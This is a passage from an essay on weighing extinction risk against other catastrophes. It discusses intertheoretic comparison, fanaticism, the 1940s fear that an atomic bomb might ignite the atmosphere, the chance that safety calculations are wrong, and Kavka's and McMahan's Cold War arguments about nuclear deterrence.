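In the invented comparison of moral theories, good survival was worth 1,000 and the tyranny −500 under total utilitarianism. Under a view on which suffering counts ten times as much, the values were 100 and −9,500, so r was 95. If someone has 90% credence in total utilitarianism and 10% in this suffering-focused view, the averaged values are 910 for good survival and −1,400 for the tyranny. This makes r about 1.5 and the limit 1.27 points, so the option passes.

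She could also describe the suffering-focused view as counting happiness a tenth as much and suffering normally. On that view, good survival is then worth 10 and the tyranny −950. The ratio is still 95, and the view still ranks every choice the same way. But the averages are now 901 and −545, r is about 0.6, the limit is 0.8 points, and the option fails. The verdict therefore depends on how she describes a theory that she thinks is probably false.

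Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison. One way around it is to act on the theory that seems most likely to be true, which here is total utilitarianism, with an r of 0.5 and a verdict against the option. But which theory is most likely depends on how she divides them. If she splits total utilitarianism into ten versions with 9% credence each, the suffering-focused view becomes the most likely theory, at 10%. Anyone who averages across theories should therefore say which unit she has held fixed, and check whether a different unit would reverse the answer.

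### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

If a 1% credence can settle the matter under expected value, so can a one-in-a-million credence when the stakes are high enough. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that r is ten billion. Her average r is then at least 10,000, provided none of the other values she considers is negative. Reducing the probability of the worse outcome by a hundredth of a percentage point would then justify any increase in extinction risk, even to certainty.

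Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff decide a choice. In Bostrom's example, "Pascal's mugging", a stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises him an astronomical reward. However unlikely the man thinks it is that the stranger will keep his promise, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value if the promised reward is large enough.

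Tarsney (2019) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that the problem also affects real decisions. He quotes a calculation by Bostrom in which the future might contain 10⁵² lives. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would have a higher expected value than saving a billion people. Tarsney objects that expected value reasoning requires people to choose such long shots, though he doesn't think choosing them is irrational.

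Fanaticism doesn't obviously favour the risky option in our trade-off. If the future could contain an astronomical amount of suffering, it could presumably also contain an astronomical number of good lives, which extinction would prevent. Both g and w would then be enormous, and r would be the ratio of two numbers we know almost nothing about. Infinite values make the problem worse because, as Tarsney notes, we can't use expected value to compare anything with an option that has some chance of an infinitely good outcome and some chance of an infinitely bad one.

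There is a serious argument for accepting fanaticism. Most people would call it an improvement to reduce the chance of a good outcome by 1% if the outcome also became a thousand times better. But after about 1,375 such steps, a certainty has become a one-in-a-million chance of something unimaginably good. Anyone who prefers the original certainty has to reject one of the steps or deny that a series of improvements must end in something better, and both are hard to accept.

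A simple response is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. With a threshold of one in a million, the man keeps his wallet. But suppose a weapons programme consists of a thousand tests, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone. Judged separately, each test counts as having zero risk, but together they carry a risk of about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the threshold. The rule needs a principle for grouping decisions and a reason for choosing that threshold.

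Tarsney proposes a different rule, based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. In the first example, option A has a 99% chance of an outcome no worse than extinction, compared with 97% for option B, but a 95% chance of good survival, compared with 96% for B. Neither option dominates the other, so the rule as described so far permits both.

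The rule becomes more demanding for someone who cares about the total value in the universe and is very unsure how much there already is. Tarsney shows that, with enough of this uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value dominates. This happens much less readily when that option's advantage depends on a tiny probability of an extreme outcome.

For example, suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the total is below 0 and a one-in-2,000 chance that it is between 0 and 1. She can give up one unit for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge prize. Giving up the unit moves the total below 0 whenever it was between 0 and 1, which raises the chance of a negative total by 0.05 percentage points. However large the prize is, it can make the total positive in only one in a million of the negative cases. Taking the gamble therefore doesn't dominate keeping the unit, and she may refuse.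 She could be required to take it only if the chance of winning were at least about one in a thousand.

It seems strange that what she ought to do depends on how much value there is in places she can't affect, though Tarsney defends this in part of his paper. The background also has to be independent of the choice, so when humanity's survival is at stake, it can't include humanity's own future and has to consist of things like past lives and distant civilizations. If their value is small compared with that of humanity's future, stochastic dominance may permit both A and B, which would give her little help in choosing between them.

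The same worry arises for precaution. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers whether taking tiny probabilities seriously would prohibit almost everything, as long as somebody claimed a large enough harm. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, answer this worry with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping it would destroy the world, or that *not* dropping it would, and without a plausible mechanism the two possibilities balance. This reply works for pencils and probably for muggers, but not when somebody has found a mechanism and nobody is sure how unlikely it is.

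### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons, and Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. Its heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy and perhaps heating the surrounding air enough for the reaction to spread. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled the conversation in a 1991 interview that Horgan prints in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was about to lead the laboratory, called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

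Oppenheimer and Compton talked at Compton's holiday home by a lake in Michigan. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the visit to July 1943, but *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) puts it in the summer of 1942, which agrees with Bethe. According to Compton's memoir, they concluded that they needed further experiments to be sure the reaction would not run away. Bethe meanwhile did his own calculation and found ignition "incredibly unlikely".

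The best-known calculation is in the Los Alamos report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dated August 1946, a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945. The reaction can spread only if fusion in each newly heated layer of air produces energy faster than the layer loses it. The layer loses energy mainly as x-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The three physicists calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and called the ratio of loss to production the safety factor. If the ratio stays above 1, the reaction dies out.

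Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski and his colleagues chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They estimated the reaction rate from the geometrical size of the nuclei, as if nearly every collision with enough energy led to fusion. The safety factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature. Its lowest values came at more than 100 billion degrees, whereas Bethe (1946) expected the air around a bomb to reach about one million. In a large enough fireball, the x-rays would also take extra energy from the electrons they struck, which would cool the air further. (Physicists call this Compton scattering, after the man Oppenheimer had gone to see.)

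LA-602 nevertheless concluded that there was a distant possibility that the atmosphere might burn in some less simple way than the one it had analysed. It recommended further work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support. Wiescher and Langanke judge that without measured reaction rates, scientists at the time could not call ignition impossible. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the rates, and physicists there found that fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed.

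### Did Compton accept three chances in a million?

The story became widely known through the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote about a conversation with Compton in the newspaper supplement *The American Weekly* in 1959. She reported that he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. She also wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

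There are good reasons to doubt the number. Horgan's article gives it as one in three million, but Buck's paragraph, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, gives three in one million, which is nine times larger. A comparison of energy rates like the one in LA-602 produces a safety factor, not a probability, so it is hard to see where the figure came from. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. When the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

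The remark about the Nazis is better supported. In Nautilus, the science writer Philip Ball questions how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. That counts against the interview, but it also suggests that the words were Compton's own. Salisbury CND (2025), a local disarmament group, says the remark appears in the memoir. It also quotes, from Ord's *The Precipice*, Compton's condition that unless the scientists reached a firm conclusion that atomic bombs could not explode the air or the sea, the bombs "must never be made". The condition contains no number.

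Bethe's account also needs some care. He was speaking almost fifty years later, and he dated Compton's interview to about 1947 or 1948 instead of 1959. He also said that the question was "absolutely clear" before Trinity, although the experiments that confirmed the reaction rates came years after the test. Still, he was right about the physics, and he plausibly explained Compton's lasting worry by saying that Compton never saw the calculations.

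### What so strict a limit would imply

Suppose Compton did set a limit of three in a million on the risk of extinction, and he expected the bomb to cut the chance of a Nazi victory by 10 percentage points. At the limit, 0.000003 = 0.1 × (1 + r), so 1 + r is 0.00003 and r is −0.99997. A Nazi-ruled world would have to be worth 99.997% as much as a free one. Nobody who describes Nazi rule as slavery could believe that. Refusing to accept any risk of extinction implies that a Nazi-ruled world is as good as a free one.

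If a Nazi-ruled world were worth no more than extinction, a limit of three in a million would make sense only if δ, the amount by which the bomb cut the chance of a Nazi victory, were as small as three in a million. Compton had reason to think δ was much larger in 1942, when American scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the time of Trinity, Germany had surrendered, and the case for the test rested on the war with Japan.

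Compton may have expected Nazi rule to end. In the earlier example, a century under a world regime was worth −5 instead of 1, a loss of 6. If 200,000 good centuries, or 20 million years, lie ahead, that loss is 0.003% of humanity's future. Someone who expected so long a future and was sure of recovery could defend the limit by expected value. He would have to be very sure, though, because even a 1% chance that the regime is permanent and no better than extinction makes 1 + r at least 0.01. That raises the limit to one in a thousand, over 300 times the limit Buck reported.

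The scientists in 1942 also had an option besides building the bomb or giving up. They could do more calculations while the rest of the project went ahead, and lose almost nothing by it. Demanding near-certainty is sensible in that situation, because a strict standard usually leads to more checking and only rarely to abandoning the bomb. The condition in the memoir reads more like such a standard of proof than like the risk Compton would accept to defeat Hitler, so it would be a mistake to infer his r from it.

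Compton may also have had reasons beyond expected value for setting a strict limit. He may have given the worst outcome extra weight, or thought it worse to destroy humanity himself than to fail to stop someone else from enslaving it. A strict limit can also leave room for mistakes, since the real risk may be higher than a calculated three in a million.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

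When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they give its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, so that

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the reader's total estimate is about a thousand times the report's. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

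The chance that an expert calculation is wrong is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical papers which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals retract papers only for serious flaws that somebody notices. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, but nobody has a good estimate of how often calculations of extinction risk are wrong.

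An estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. A mistake in calculation can be as simple as mixing metric and imperial units, which destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

The Castle Bravo test of 1954 is an example of a failed model. The Los Alamos designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out reactions of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The designers made this mistake even though they were experts, the subject was well studied, and they knew that lives were at stake.

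LA-602 exaggerated the reaction rate, which protects against an error in that rate but not against an overlooked process. An overlooked process is what went wrong at Castle Bravo, and the paper's closing caution seems to refer to this kind of error.

The formula also applies to Bethe's claim that ignition is impossible. That claim makes P(X | A) zero, but in 1945 P(X) was still above zero for anyone who thought the argument might be wrong. If the argument had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and ignition had a one in a thousand chance given a flaw, the risk was one in a million, which meets Compton's supposed limit. If both chances were one in a hundred, the risk was one in ten thousand, about 33 times the limit. Whether the test met the limit therefore depended on guesses about how reliable the argument was. In 1946 Bethe granted that some scientists might see a remote chance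 of an error in the theory, though he thought nuclear war was an immeasurably greater danger.

Particle accelerators later raised the same problem. Critics feared that collisions at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create a kind of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space without destroying the stars. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

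The safety argument had a gap. If such collisions did destroy planets, only people on lucky planets would be left to study the evidence, so our own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the gap turned out to be harmless, but the experts had not known that when they declared the collider safe.

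Very small probability estimates are therefore less informative than they look. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the dangers of such experiments. Revising that figure to 10⁻²⁰ shouldn't change anyone's mind about safety, because the chance of an overlooked mistake is far larger than either number.

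Extra uncertainty could as easily lower a risk of 50% as raise it, but a risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. Ord and colleagues argue that independent arguments help answer the objection that no amount of work could show that something is safe because every argument might be flawed. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

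Bethe's second argument was that the elements in air and water are also common in stars, where they don't explode even though temperatures reach about 20 million degrees. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' estimates of those temperatures depended on theory. His two arguments also relied on much of the same physics, so the chance that both were wrong was higher than the product of their separate chances of being wrong.

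The possibility of a flawed argument matters most for the break-even condition when an option's defenders claim that ε is negligible. Suppose they calculate an added extinction risk of one in a billion, and the option averts one chance in ten million of the worse outcome. With r = 3, the limit on ε is four in ten million, so the option passes by a factor of 400. If the possibility of a flawed argument raises ε to one in a million, the option fails. Adding one in a million hardly affects the example at the start of this section, where ε would rise from 1 percentage point to 1.0001.

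Doubt about the argument for δ has a different effect. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean that the option averts nothing, δ falls by only 0.1%. Halving δ would take a 50% chance of such a flaw, or a smaller chance of one that makes the option backfire.

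## Choosing when only the order of the risks is known: the Cold War argument

Many people who argued about nuclear weapons during the Cold War thought they could tell which of two disasters was worse and which was more likely, but they had no figures they would have defended. They therefore couldn't test how wrong their estimates could be. In the 1980s, the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Jeff McMahan worked out what people in this position should choose, and they reached opposite conclusions.

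### Red or dead

In 1958, the philosopher Bertrand Russell accepted that nuclear disarmament would probably lead to communist domination. He still preferred domination to the prospect of nuclear war, according to a report from that February. Christianity Today quoted the report in an attack on such views. Russell became associated with the slogan "better red than dead", and The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* regretted that this association kept people from taking his writing on war seriously.

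The American philosopher Sidney Hook debated Russell in the magazine *The New Leader*. Hook was convinced that there would be no nuclear war if the West was ready to defend itself with nuclear weapons. He thought that promising to disarm regardless of what the Soviet Union did would only make Soviet leaders less willing to bargain. Four years later, Hook (1962) called it absurd to think that war and surrender were the only alternatives, since the existing balance of terror was neither and might continue until both sides disarmed under controls. He also warned that the West could end up "both Red and Dead", a possibility that the slogan leaves out.

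Hook argued that communist domination might last. Resistance movements under Hitler could hope for help from countries that were still free or still fighting him. A communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered resistance fighters, and people who had disarmed to avoid destruction would have the same reason to hand the fighters over. Hook was describing the Soviet system, but Caplan later made a similar argument about a world regime without rivals.

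Another contributor to Hook's symposium, *The Cold War and the West* (1962), dismissed both slogans. That writer thought the extreme choice might come one day, but saw no point in making it in advance while many other options remained.

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers compared the bomb with totalitarian rule in *The Future of Mankind* (1958). "By one, we lose life; by the other, a life that is worth living," he wrote, in a passage that Time's *Books* (1961) quotes. He considered neither loss certain, since using one bomb might not lead to using them all or kill everyone, and people who had submitted to totalitarian rule might eventually regain their freedom.

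Jaspers thought humanity would probably destroy itself, according to Bousquet's *Nuclear existentialism* (2024). He believed that fear could postpone nuclear war, but that miscalculation or desperation would eventually cause it unless people changed morally and abolished war. He also regarded willingness to sacrifice as "the foundation of true humanity", so he could hardly treat survival as the highest value.

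His two doubts affect even the ranking of the disasters. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and good survival is worth 10, suppose a nuclear war has a 20% chance of killing everyone and otherwise leaves a future worth 7. The war is then worth 5.6. If domination is worth −5 if permanent and 9 if it ends, a 10% chance of permanence makes it worth 7.6, which is better than war, but a 30% chance makes it worth 4.8, which is worse. Someone who says she knows only the order of the disasters has therefore already made some rough estimates.

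### Kavka's Disaster Avoidance Principle

In 1980, Kavka analysed whether a superpower should keep its nuclear deterrent. Keeping it carries a smaller risk of a graver disaster, nuclear war, while giving it up carries a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by the other superpower. As McMahan reports, Kavka assumed that the chooser has no reliable figures for how likely or how bad each disaster is, but is confident about which is more likely and which is worse. He called this "two-dimensional uncertainty".

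Expected value is hard to use here because the order of the risks does not settle which policy is better. In a simplified example, nuclear war has a value of 0, domination 4 and a future with neither 10, and disarmament risks only domination while deterrence risks only war. If disarmament carries a 20% chance of domination, its expected value is 8.8. The expected value of deterrence is 9.8 if the chance of war is 2%, but 8.2 if it is 18%. War is less likely than domination in both cases, but deterrence is the better policy only in the first.

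The maximin rule, which needs no probabilities, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If war can happen only under deterrence, maximin requires disarmament, even if disarmament made domination certain and the chance of war under deterrence were one in a billion. Kavka found maximin implausible for choices of this kind. The rule makes no use of the chooser's knowledge that war is the less likely disaster. A person who followed it would accept the certain loss of a leg to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death.

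If disarmament leaves even a slight chance of nuclear war, maximin gives no answer, because both policies then have the same worst outcome.

Kavka proposed the Disaster Avoidance Principle instead. Under this principle, when someone chooses between potential disasters under two-dimensional uncertainty, "it is rational to select the alternative that minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". He believed that deterrence was more likely than disarmament to avoid both disasters, and concluded that deterrence was permissible on utilitarian grounds.

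The principle gives the same answer as the break-even condition at r = 0, where only the total chance of disaster matters. Nuclear war takes the place of extinction, with a value of 0, and domination is the outcome that deterrence averts. Deterrence passes the principle's test whenever the risk of war it adds (ε) is smaller than the risk of domination it removes (δ), as if domination were exactly as bad as war.

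But Kavka described war as the worse disaster, which makes r negative. If domination is worth 4 and good survival 10, r is −0.4. Reducing the risk of domination by five points then justifies adding less than three points of war risk by expected value, while the Disaster Avoidance Principle allows any increase under five. His rule therefore always permits deterrence somewhat too readily. The error is small if the difference in value between the two disasters is small compared with the benefit of avoiding both.

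### McMahan's argument for disarmament

McMahan compares the same two disasters but concludes that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons. This is his argument, slightly shortened:

1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for (a) future generations, (b) people in the United States and allied countries, and (c) people everywhere else.
2. It is therefore considerably more important to prevent nuclear war than to prevent Soviet domination.
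3. The present policy of deterrence has a high probability of preventing Soviet domination, but also a significant probability of leading to nuclear war, even within about 30 years.
4. Giving up nuclear weapons and relying on non-nuclear defence would make war less likely and domination more likely, but would not raise the probability of domination by significantly more than it lowered the probability of war.
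5. The other bad effects of this change would not outweigh its benefit, even when added to the higher risk of domination.
6. A policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely, provided that the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and that other bad effects do not outweigh the gain.
7. Unilateral nuclear disarmament with non-nuclear defence would therefore be better than the present policy.

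**Premise 1.** McMahan expects a nuclear war to kill most people in the West, and he thinks most of them would have found life under Soviet rule worth living. Those who did not could still choose death. The survivors of the war would probably live under authoritarian governments anyway, so the war would not preserve the freedom they had fought for.

The philosopher Anthony Kenny makes a similar point in *The Logic of Deterrence*. He grants that some individuals may prefer dying in a nuclear attack to living under Russian rule, but doubts that many do. Even in the worst days of martial law, he argues, nobody could believe that the Polish people wanted the West to drop a nuclear bomb on Warsaw to end their suffering. This is good evidence about life in Poland but weaker evidence about a worldwide regime, because Poles could still hope for help or change from outside.

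Premise 1a is the main difference between McMahan's argument and others against deterrence. When he wrote the essay in 1983, most scientists thought a nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction, and he claimed only that such a war would greatly reduce the number of future people and the quality of their lives. He later added a note saying that research on "nuclear winter" had made extinction look much more likely, which strengthened his argument.

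If settling a second planet would double the number of future people, failing to settle it would prevent as many lives as extinction on Earth would. McMahan also asks why extinction nevertheless seems far worse. His answer is that extinction would also end the development of human culture and take much of the meaning out of people's present lives. If culture would continue under Soviet rule, these considerations raise the value of both domination and good survival. Adding the same amount to both moves r closer to −1, so averting domination justifies less extinction risk.

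**Premise 3.** McMahan gives several reasons to think that deterrence could lead to war. Each side was building missiles that could destroy the other's missiles, which gave both a reason to strike first. False alarms were frequent. One country's weapons also encouraged others to build their own. China responded to the American and Soviet arsenals, India to China's, and Pakistan to India's.

He admits that his argument would be less likely to succeed without this premise. If deterrence carries only a 1% risk of war, disarmament can't reduce that risk by more than one percentage point, but it might increase the risk of domination by ten.

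One objection to Premise 4 is that disarming might invite a nuclear attack. McMahan replies that Soviet leaders would no longer have a defensive reason to attack. They might use or threaten a few nuclear strikes to force a surrender, but he counts this as a way of achieving domination and reserves the term "nuclear war" for widespread destruction. The harms of domination then have to include some nuclear destruction.

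McMahan thinks several things would discourage such blackmail. Threats might drive the United States to rearm and frighten other countries into building nuclear weapons. Even if the blackmail worked, the Soviet Union would have to control a large and hostile population. He acknowledges that he can only speculate about how much disarmament would increase the risk of domination. He finds it hard to believe that the increase would be significantly greater than the fall in the risk of war, but he can't show that it wouldn't be.

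Lackey (1985) argues in *Immoral Risks* that a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack after American disarmament. So even if disarmament made a nuclear attack ten times as likely, it would reduce the expected number of deaths. The comparison shows that the outcome called "nuclear war" may be much worse under one policy than under another, though it cannot settle how bad domination would be.

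The main worry about premise 5 is conventional war, because the Soviet Union might be less afraid to invade Western Europe if nobody threatened to respond with nuclear weapons. McMahan answers that NATO could build non-nuclear forces strong enough to defeat an invasion. NATO's European members already had a larger combined economy than the whole Warsaw Pact.

**Premise 6** is the one that conflicts with Kavka's principle. By expected value, disarmament is better when the increase in the risk of domination is less than the decrease in the risk of war divided by 1 + r. If domination is halfway between war and good survival, r is −0.5 and the increase can be up to twice the decrease. In the earlier example, where a world regime ruled for one century out of 99, r was about −0.94, so the increase could be more than 16 times the decrease.

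Premise 6 is therefore cautious if war means extinction and domination would eventually end. McMahan recognizes that the acceptable increase depends on how much worse war is. If domination is almost as bad as war, it is not "significantly less bad", so the premise does not apply. If someone thinks domination is much *worse* than war, the same premise could support deterrence.

McMahan claims only that disarmament is better than the existing policy. He leaves open whether a third policy, minimal deterrence, would be better than both. Under minimal deterrence, the United States would keep the smallest arsenal that could reliably deter a nuclear attack and would use it for nothing else. The United States could then see how the Soviet Union responded to its restraint before deciding whether to give up the remaining weapons.

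### Whether anyone knows the order

In defending deterrence, Kavka assumes that war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament. McMahan points out that this assumption is not enough to justify deterrence, because each policy can lead to either disaster. The invented numbers below satisfy Kavka's assumption.

| Policy | Nuclear war | Domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
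| Deterrence | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| Disarmament | 1% | 12% | 13% |

In the table, war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament (10% against 12%), but disarmament is less likely to end in disaster overall. To know from the order alone that deterrence is safer, we would also need to know that domination under deterrence is no more likely than war after disarmament, and here it is four times as likely.

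McMahan thinks something like this may be true. He expects very little risk of large-scale nuclear war after disarmament. Domination under deterrence also seems unlikely, but the strongest supporters of deterrence had warned that even small weaknesses in America's forces might let the Soviet Union force it to surrender, so they could not easily call that risk negligible. McMahan claims only that the order of the risks is uncertain enough to make the principle hard to apply, not that he has shown Kavka's order to be wrong.

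His own premise 4 is open to the same doubt. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* describes estimates of the chance of nuclear war as largely intuitive and ranging from zero to certainty. It also warns that people often don't know whether a measure such as reducing arsenals would do more good than harm. If disarmament might increase the risk of war, premise 6 doesn't clearly support disarming.

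The order can also depend on how far ahead we look. Rendall (2022) argues that deterrence cannot last indefinitely, and that analysts are wrong to focus on the low probability of war in the short run. Suppose deterrence carries a 1% risk of war each year, while disarmament would carry a single 30% risk of domination. Over 30 years, the risk of war is about 26%, so war is the less likely disaster. Over 36 years, it is more than 30%, so war is the more likely one. Two people who agree on these risks could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one plans for her own lifetime and the other for several generations.

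Deterrence does not have to be permanent, though. Hook defended it partly as a way to gain time for disarmament by both sides. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without either disaster, but this is weak evidence about the earlier risk. Even with a 26% chance of war over those decades, peace would have been the most likely result.

### A case in which the rules disagree

Suppose deterrence carries a 6% risk of war and a 2% risk of domination, while disarmament carries a 1% risk of war and a 7.5% risk of domination. As before, war is worth 0 and avoiding both disasters is worth 10.

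| Rule | Comparison | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster Avoidance Principle | 8% risk of disaster under deterrence, 8.5% under disarmament | Deterrence |
| McMahan's premise 6, if domination is worth 4 | Disarmament cuts war by 5 points and adds 5.5 points of domination | Disarmament |
| Expected value, if domination is worth 4 | 9.28 for deterrence, 9.45 for disarmament | Disarmament |
| Expected value, if domination is worth 0.5 | 9.21 for deterrence, 9.19 for disarmament | Deterrence |
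| Maximin | War is the worst outcome of both | No answer |

Kavka's principle supports deterrence because the total risk is half a percentage point lower, even though war is six times as likely. Expected value supports the same choice only if domination is more than about 90% as bad as war.

The answer under premise 6 depends on treating a rise of 5.5 points as not "significantly greater" than a fall of 5, which most people would accept. If the rise were 9 points, people might disagree about whether the premise still applied. By expected value, disarmament would then be worse only if domination was worth less than about 4.4. The word "significantly" makes it easy to miss that the answer depends on how bad domination is.

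Kavka saw that his principle becomes less attractive when the risk of war is high. McMahan quotes him as saying that avoiding disaster is then "a rather forlorn hope", and that avoiding the worse disaster matters more. For example, suppose deterrence has a 90% chance of leading to war and disarmament a 95% chance of leading to domination. Deterrence is slightly more likely to avoid disaster, but if domination is worth 4, disarmament has an expected value of 4.3 and deterrence only 1. Kavka thought the actual risk of war was low. Using his principle therefore requires at least a rough idea of how large the risks are, as well as their order.

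McMahan concedes that if disarmament made domination almost certain, it might be rational to keep the deterrent even though premise 6 favoured giving it up. But this could happen only in a desperate situation. For the rise in the risk of domination to be about as small as the fall in the risk of war, some disaster would have to be almost certain under deterrence too. A person who chose deterrence in that situation would be keeping a slim chance of escaping both war and domination.

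### The case for Kavka's rule

Kavka's principle is easier to defend when people disagree about which disaster is worse. Although he assumes that war is worse, his principle depends only on the total risk, not on that ranking. Russell and Hook could both have accepted it without agreeing on how bad communist rule would be. Setting r to 0 is a natural compromise between people who think r is positive and people who think it is negative, and premise 6 offers no such compromise. A single person who can't decide whether domination is worse than war might reason the same way.

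A defender of Kavka can also answer McMahan's point about the four probabilities without precise figures. Suppose she is sure that the chance of domination under deterrence is at most 2%. Then deterrence has the lower total risk as long as war under deterrence is more than two percentage points less likely than domination after disarmament. She needs to know more than the order of the risks, but much less than a full calculation of expected value would require, and she doesn't need to know how bad either disaster is.

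The rule also gives roughly the same answer as maximizing expected value if both disasters are permanent and ruinous. As with maxipok, the difference in value between the two disasters may then be small compared with the good future that either would prevent. A follower of McMahan would reply that Soviet rule was unlikely to be permanent, so this defence works better for stable totalitarianism than for the case Kavka was discussing.

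Another objection is that deterrence puts innocent people at risk. Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, replies with the example of a person in a room with dynamite that is about to explode. She can save herself from serious injury by throwing it out of the window, but it could hurt a passer-by. He thinks she is permitted to throw it if the overall balance of good and harm supports doing so and actual harm is highly unlikely, and that the case is stronger if her family is in the room. He also thinks people can have enough reason to act even when they cannot calculate expected utilities, if the possible outcomes differ enormously.

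The example shows that shifting a risk onto others is sometimes permissible. It supports nuclear deterrence only if war is unlikely enough, and McMahan disputes that it is. The example is also less convincing when the danger is extinction, because the explosion would then kill the family along with the passers-by and leave no later generations.

McMahan uses this difference to answer a related argument that defenders of deterrence might make, that people who are willing to die for their country should also be willing to risk nuclear destruction to keep it free. A soldier may accept death only because she expects others to live on in the country she is defending. If everyone might die, she no longer has that reason. So each person's willingness to risk her own life does not imply that they would all be willing to risk everyone's life.

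### Schell's prohibition

In *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) drew a stricter conclusion about gambling with everyone's lives. He accepted that extinction was uncertain, since there might be no war, the two sides might not use all their weapons, and the natural world might withstand the damage. But he thought that once people learn that a nuclear war might lead to extinction, they have "no right to gamble", because nobody would get another chance. The probability may be a small fraction, he argued, but the stake is infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that the possibility of extinction should count morally as much as its certainty.

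This is not simple to apply, because every policy carries some risk of extinction, as Schell himself explains. He imagines a council with the power to destroy every nuclear weapon, then the factories that make them, and even the technical manuals. People would still understand the physics, so they could rebuild the weapons within a few decades at most. A world without nuclear weapons could be much safer than one with thousands of them, but some risk of nuclear extinction would remain.

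Every policy carries some risk of extinction, so a rule that forbids any such risk forbids every policy. The argument from infinity can't rank the policies either. A 4% chance of an infinite loss and a 1% chance of the same loss both have an infinite expected loss, so the argument treats them as equally bad. Schell can't have wanted this result, since he called for people to withdraw the nuclear threat without delay.

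A more useful version of his rule would be to make extinction as unlikely as possible and consider other outcomes only to break ties. This rule favours disarmament in the numerical case above if the lower risk of war also means a lower risk of extinction. But it also favours any policy that reduces the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9999%, even if that policy makes permanent domination certain. This amounts to setting r at −1 in the break-even condition, as if domination were no worse than good survival. Compton's reported limit of three in a million implied almost the same thing. The rule could also favour deterrence, for instance if disarmament set off a race to rearm that was more dangerous than the existing arsenals.

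The philosopher Martin Peterson showed that some precise versions of the precautionary principle are inconsistent with other criteria for good decisions. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* extends his results to cases where the probabilities are deeply uncertain and cases where the values cannot be compared. This casts doubt on the idea that strict precaution is exempt from ordinary standards for decisions when nobody knows the probabilities. A defender of strict precaution therefore still has to say which of the other criteria she would give up.

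Kenny defends a weaker claim than Schell's. He argues that it can be rational to refrain from an action if catastrophe is "more or less likely", even if it is not certain. He is discussing whether the West could make a limited nuclear attack, when nobody could be certain that the Soviet Union would respond by destroying Western cities. Unlike Schell's rule, Kenny's principle allows one risk to be compared with another. Supporters of deterrence can hardly reject this principle, because they expect the mere risk of retaliation to stop Soviet leaders from attacking.

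## Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

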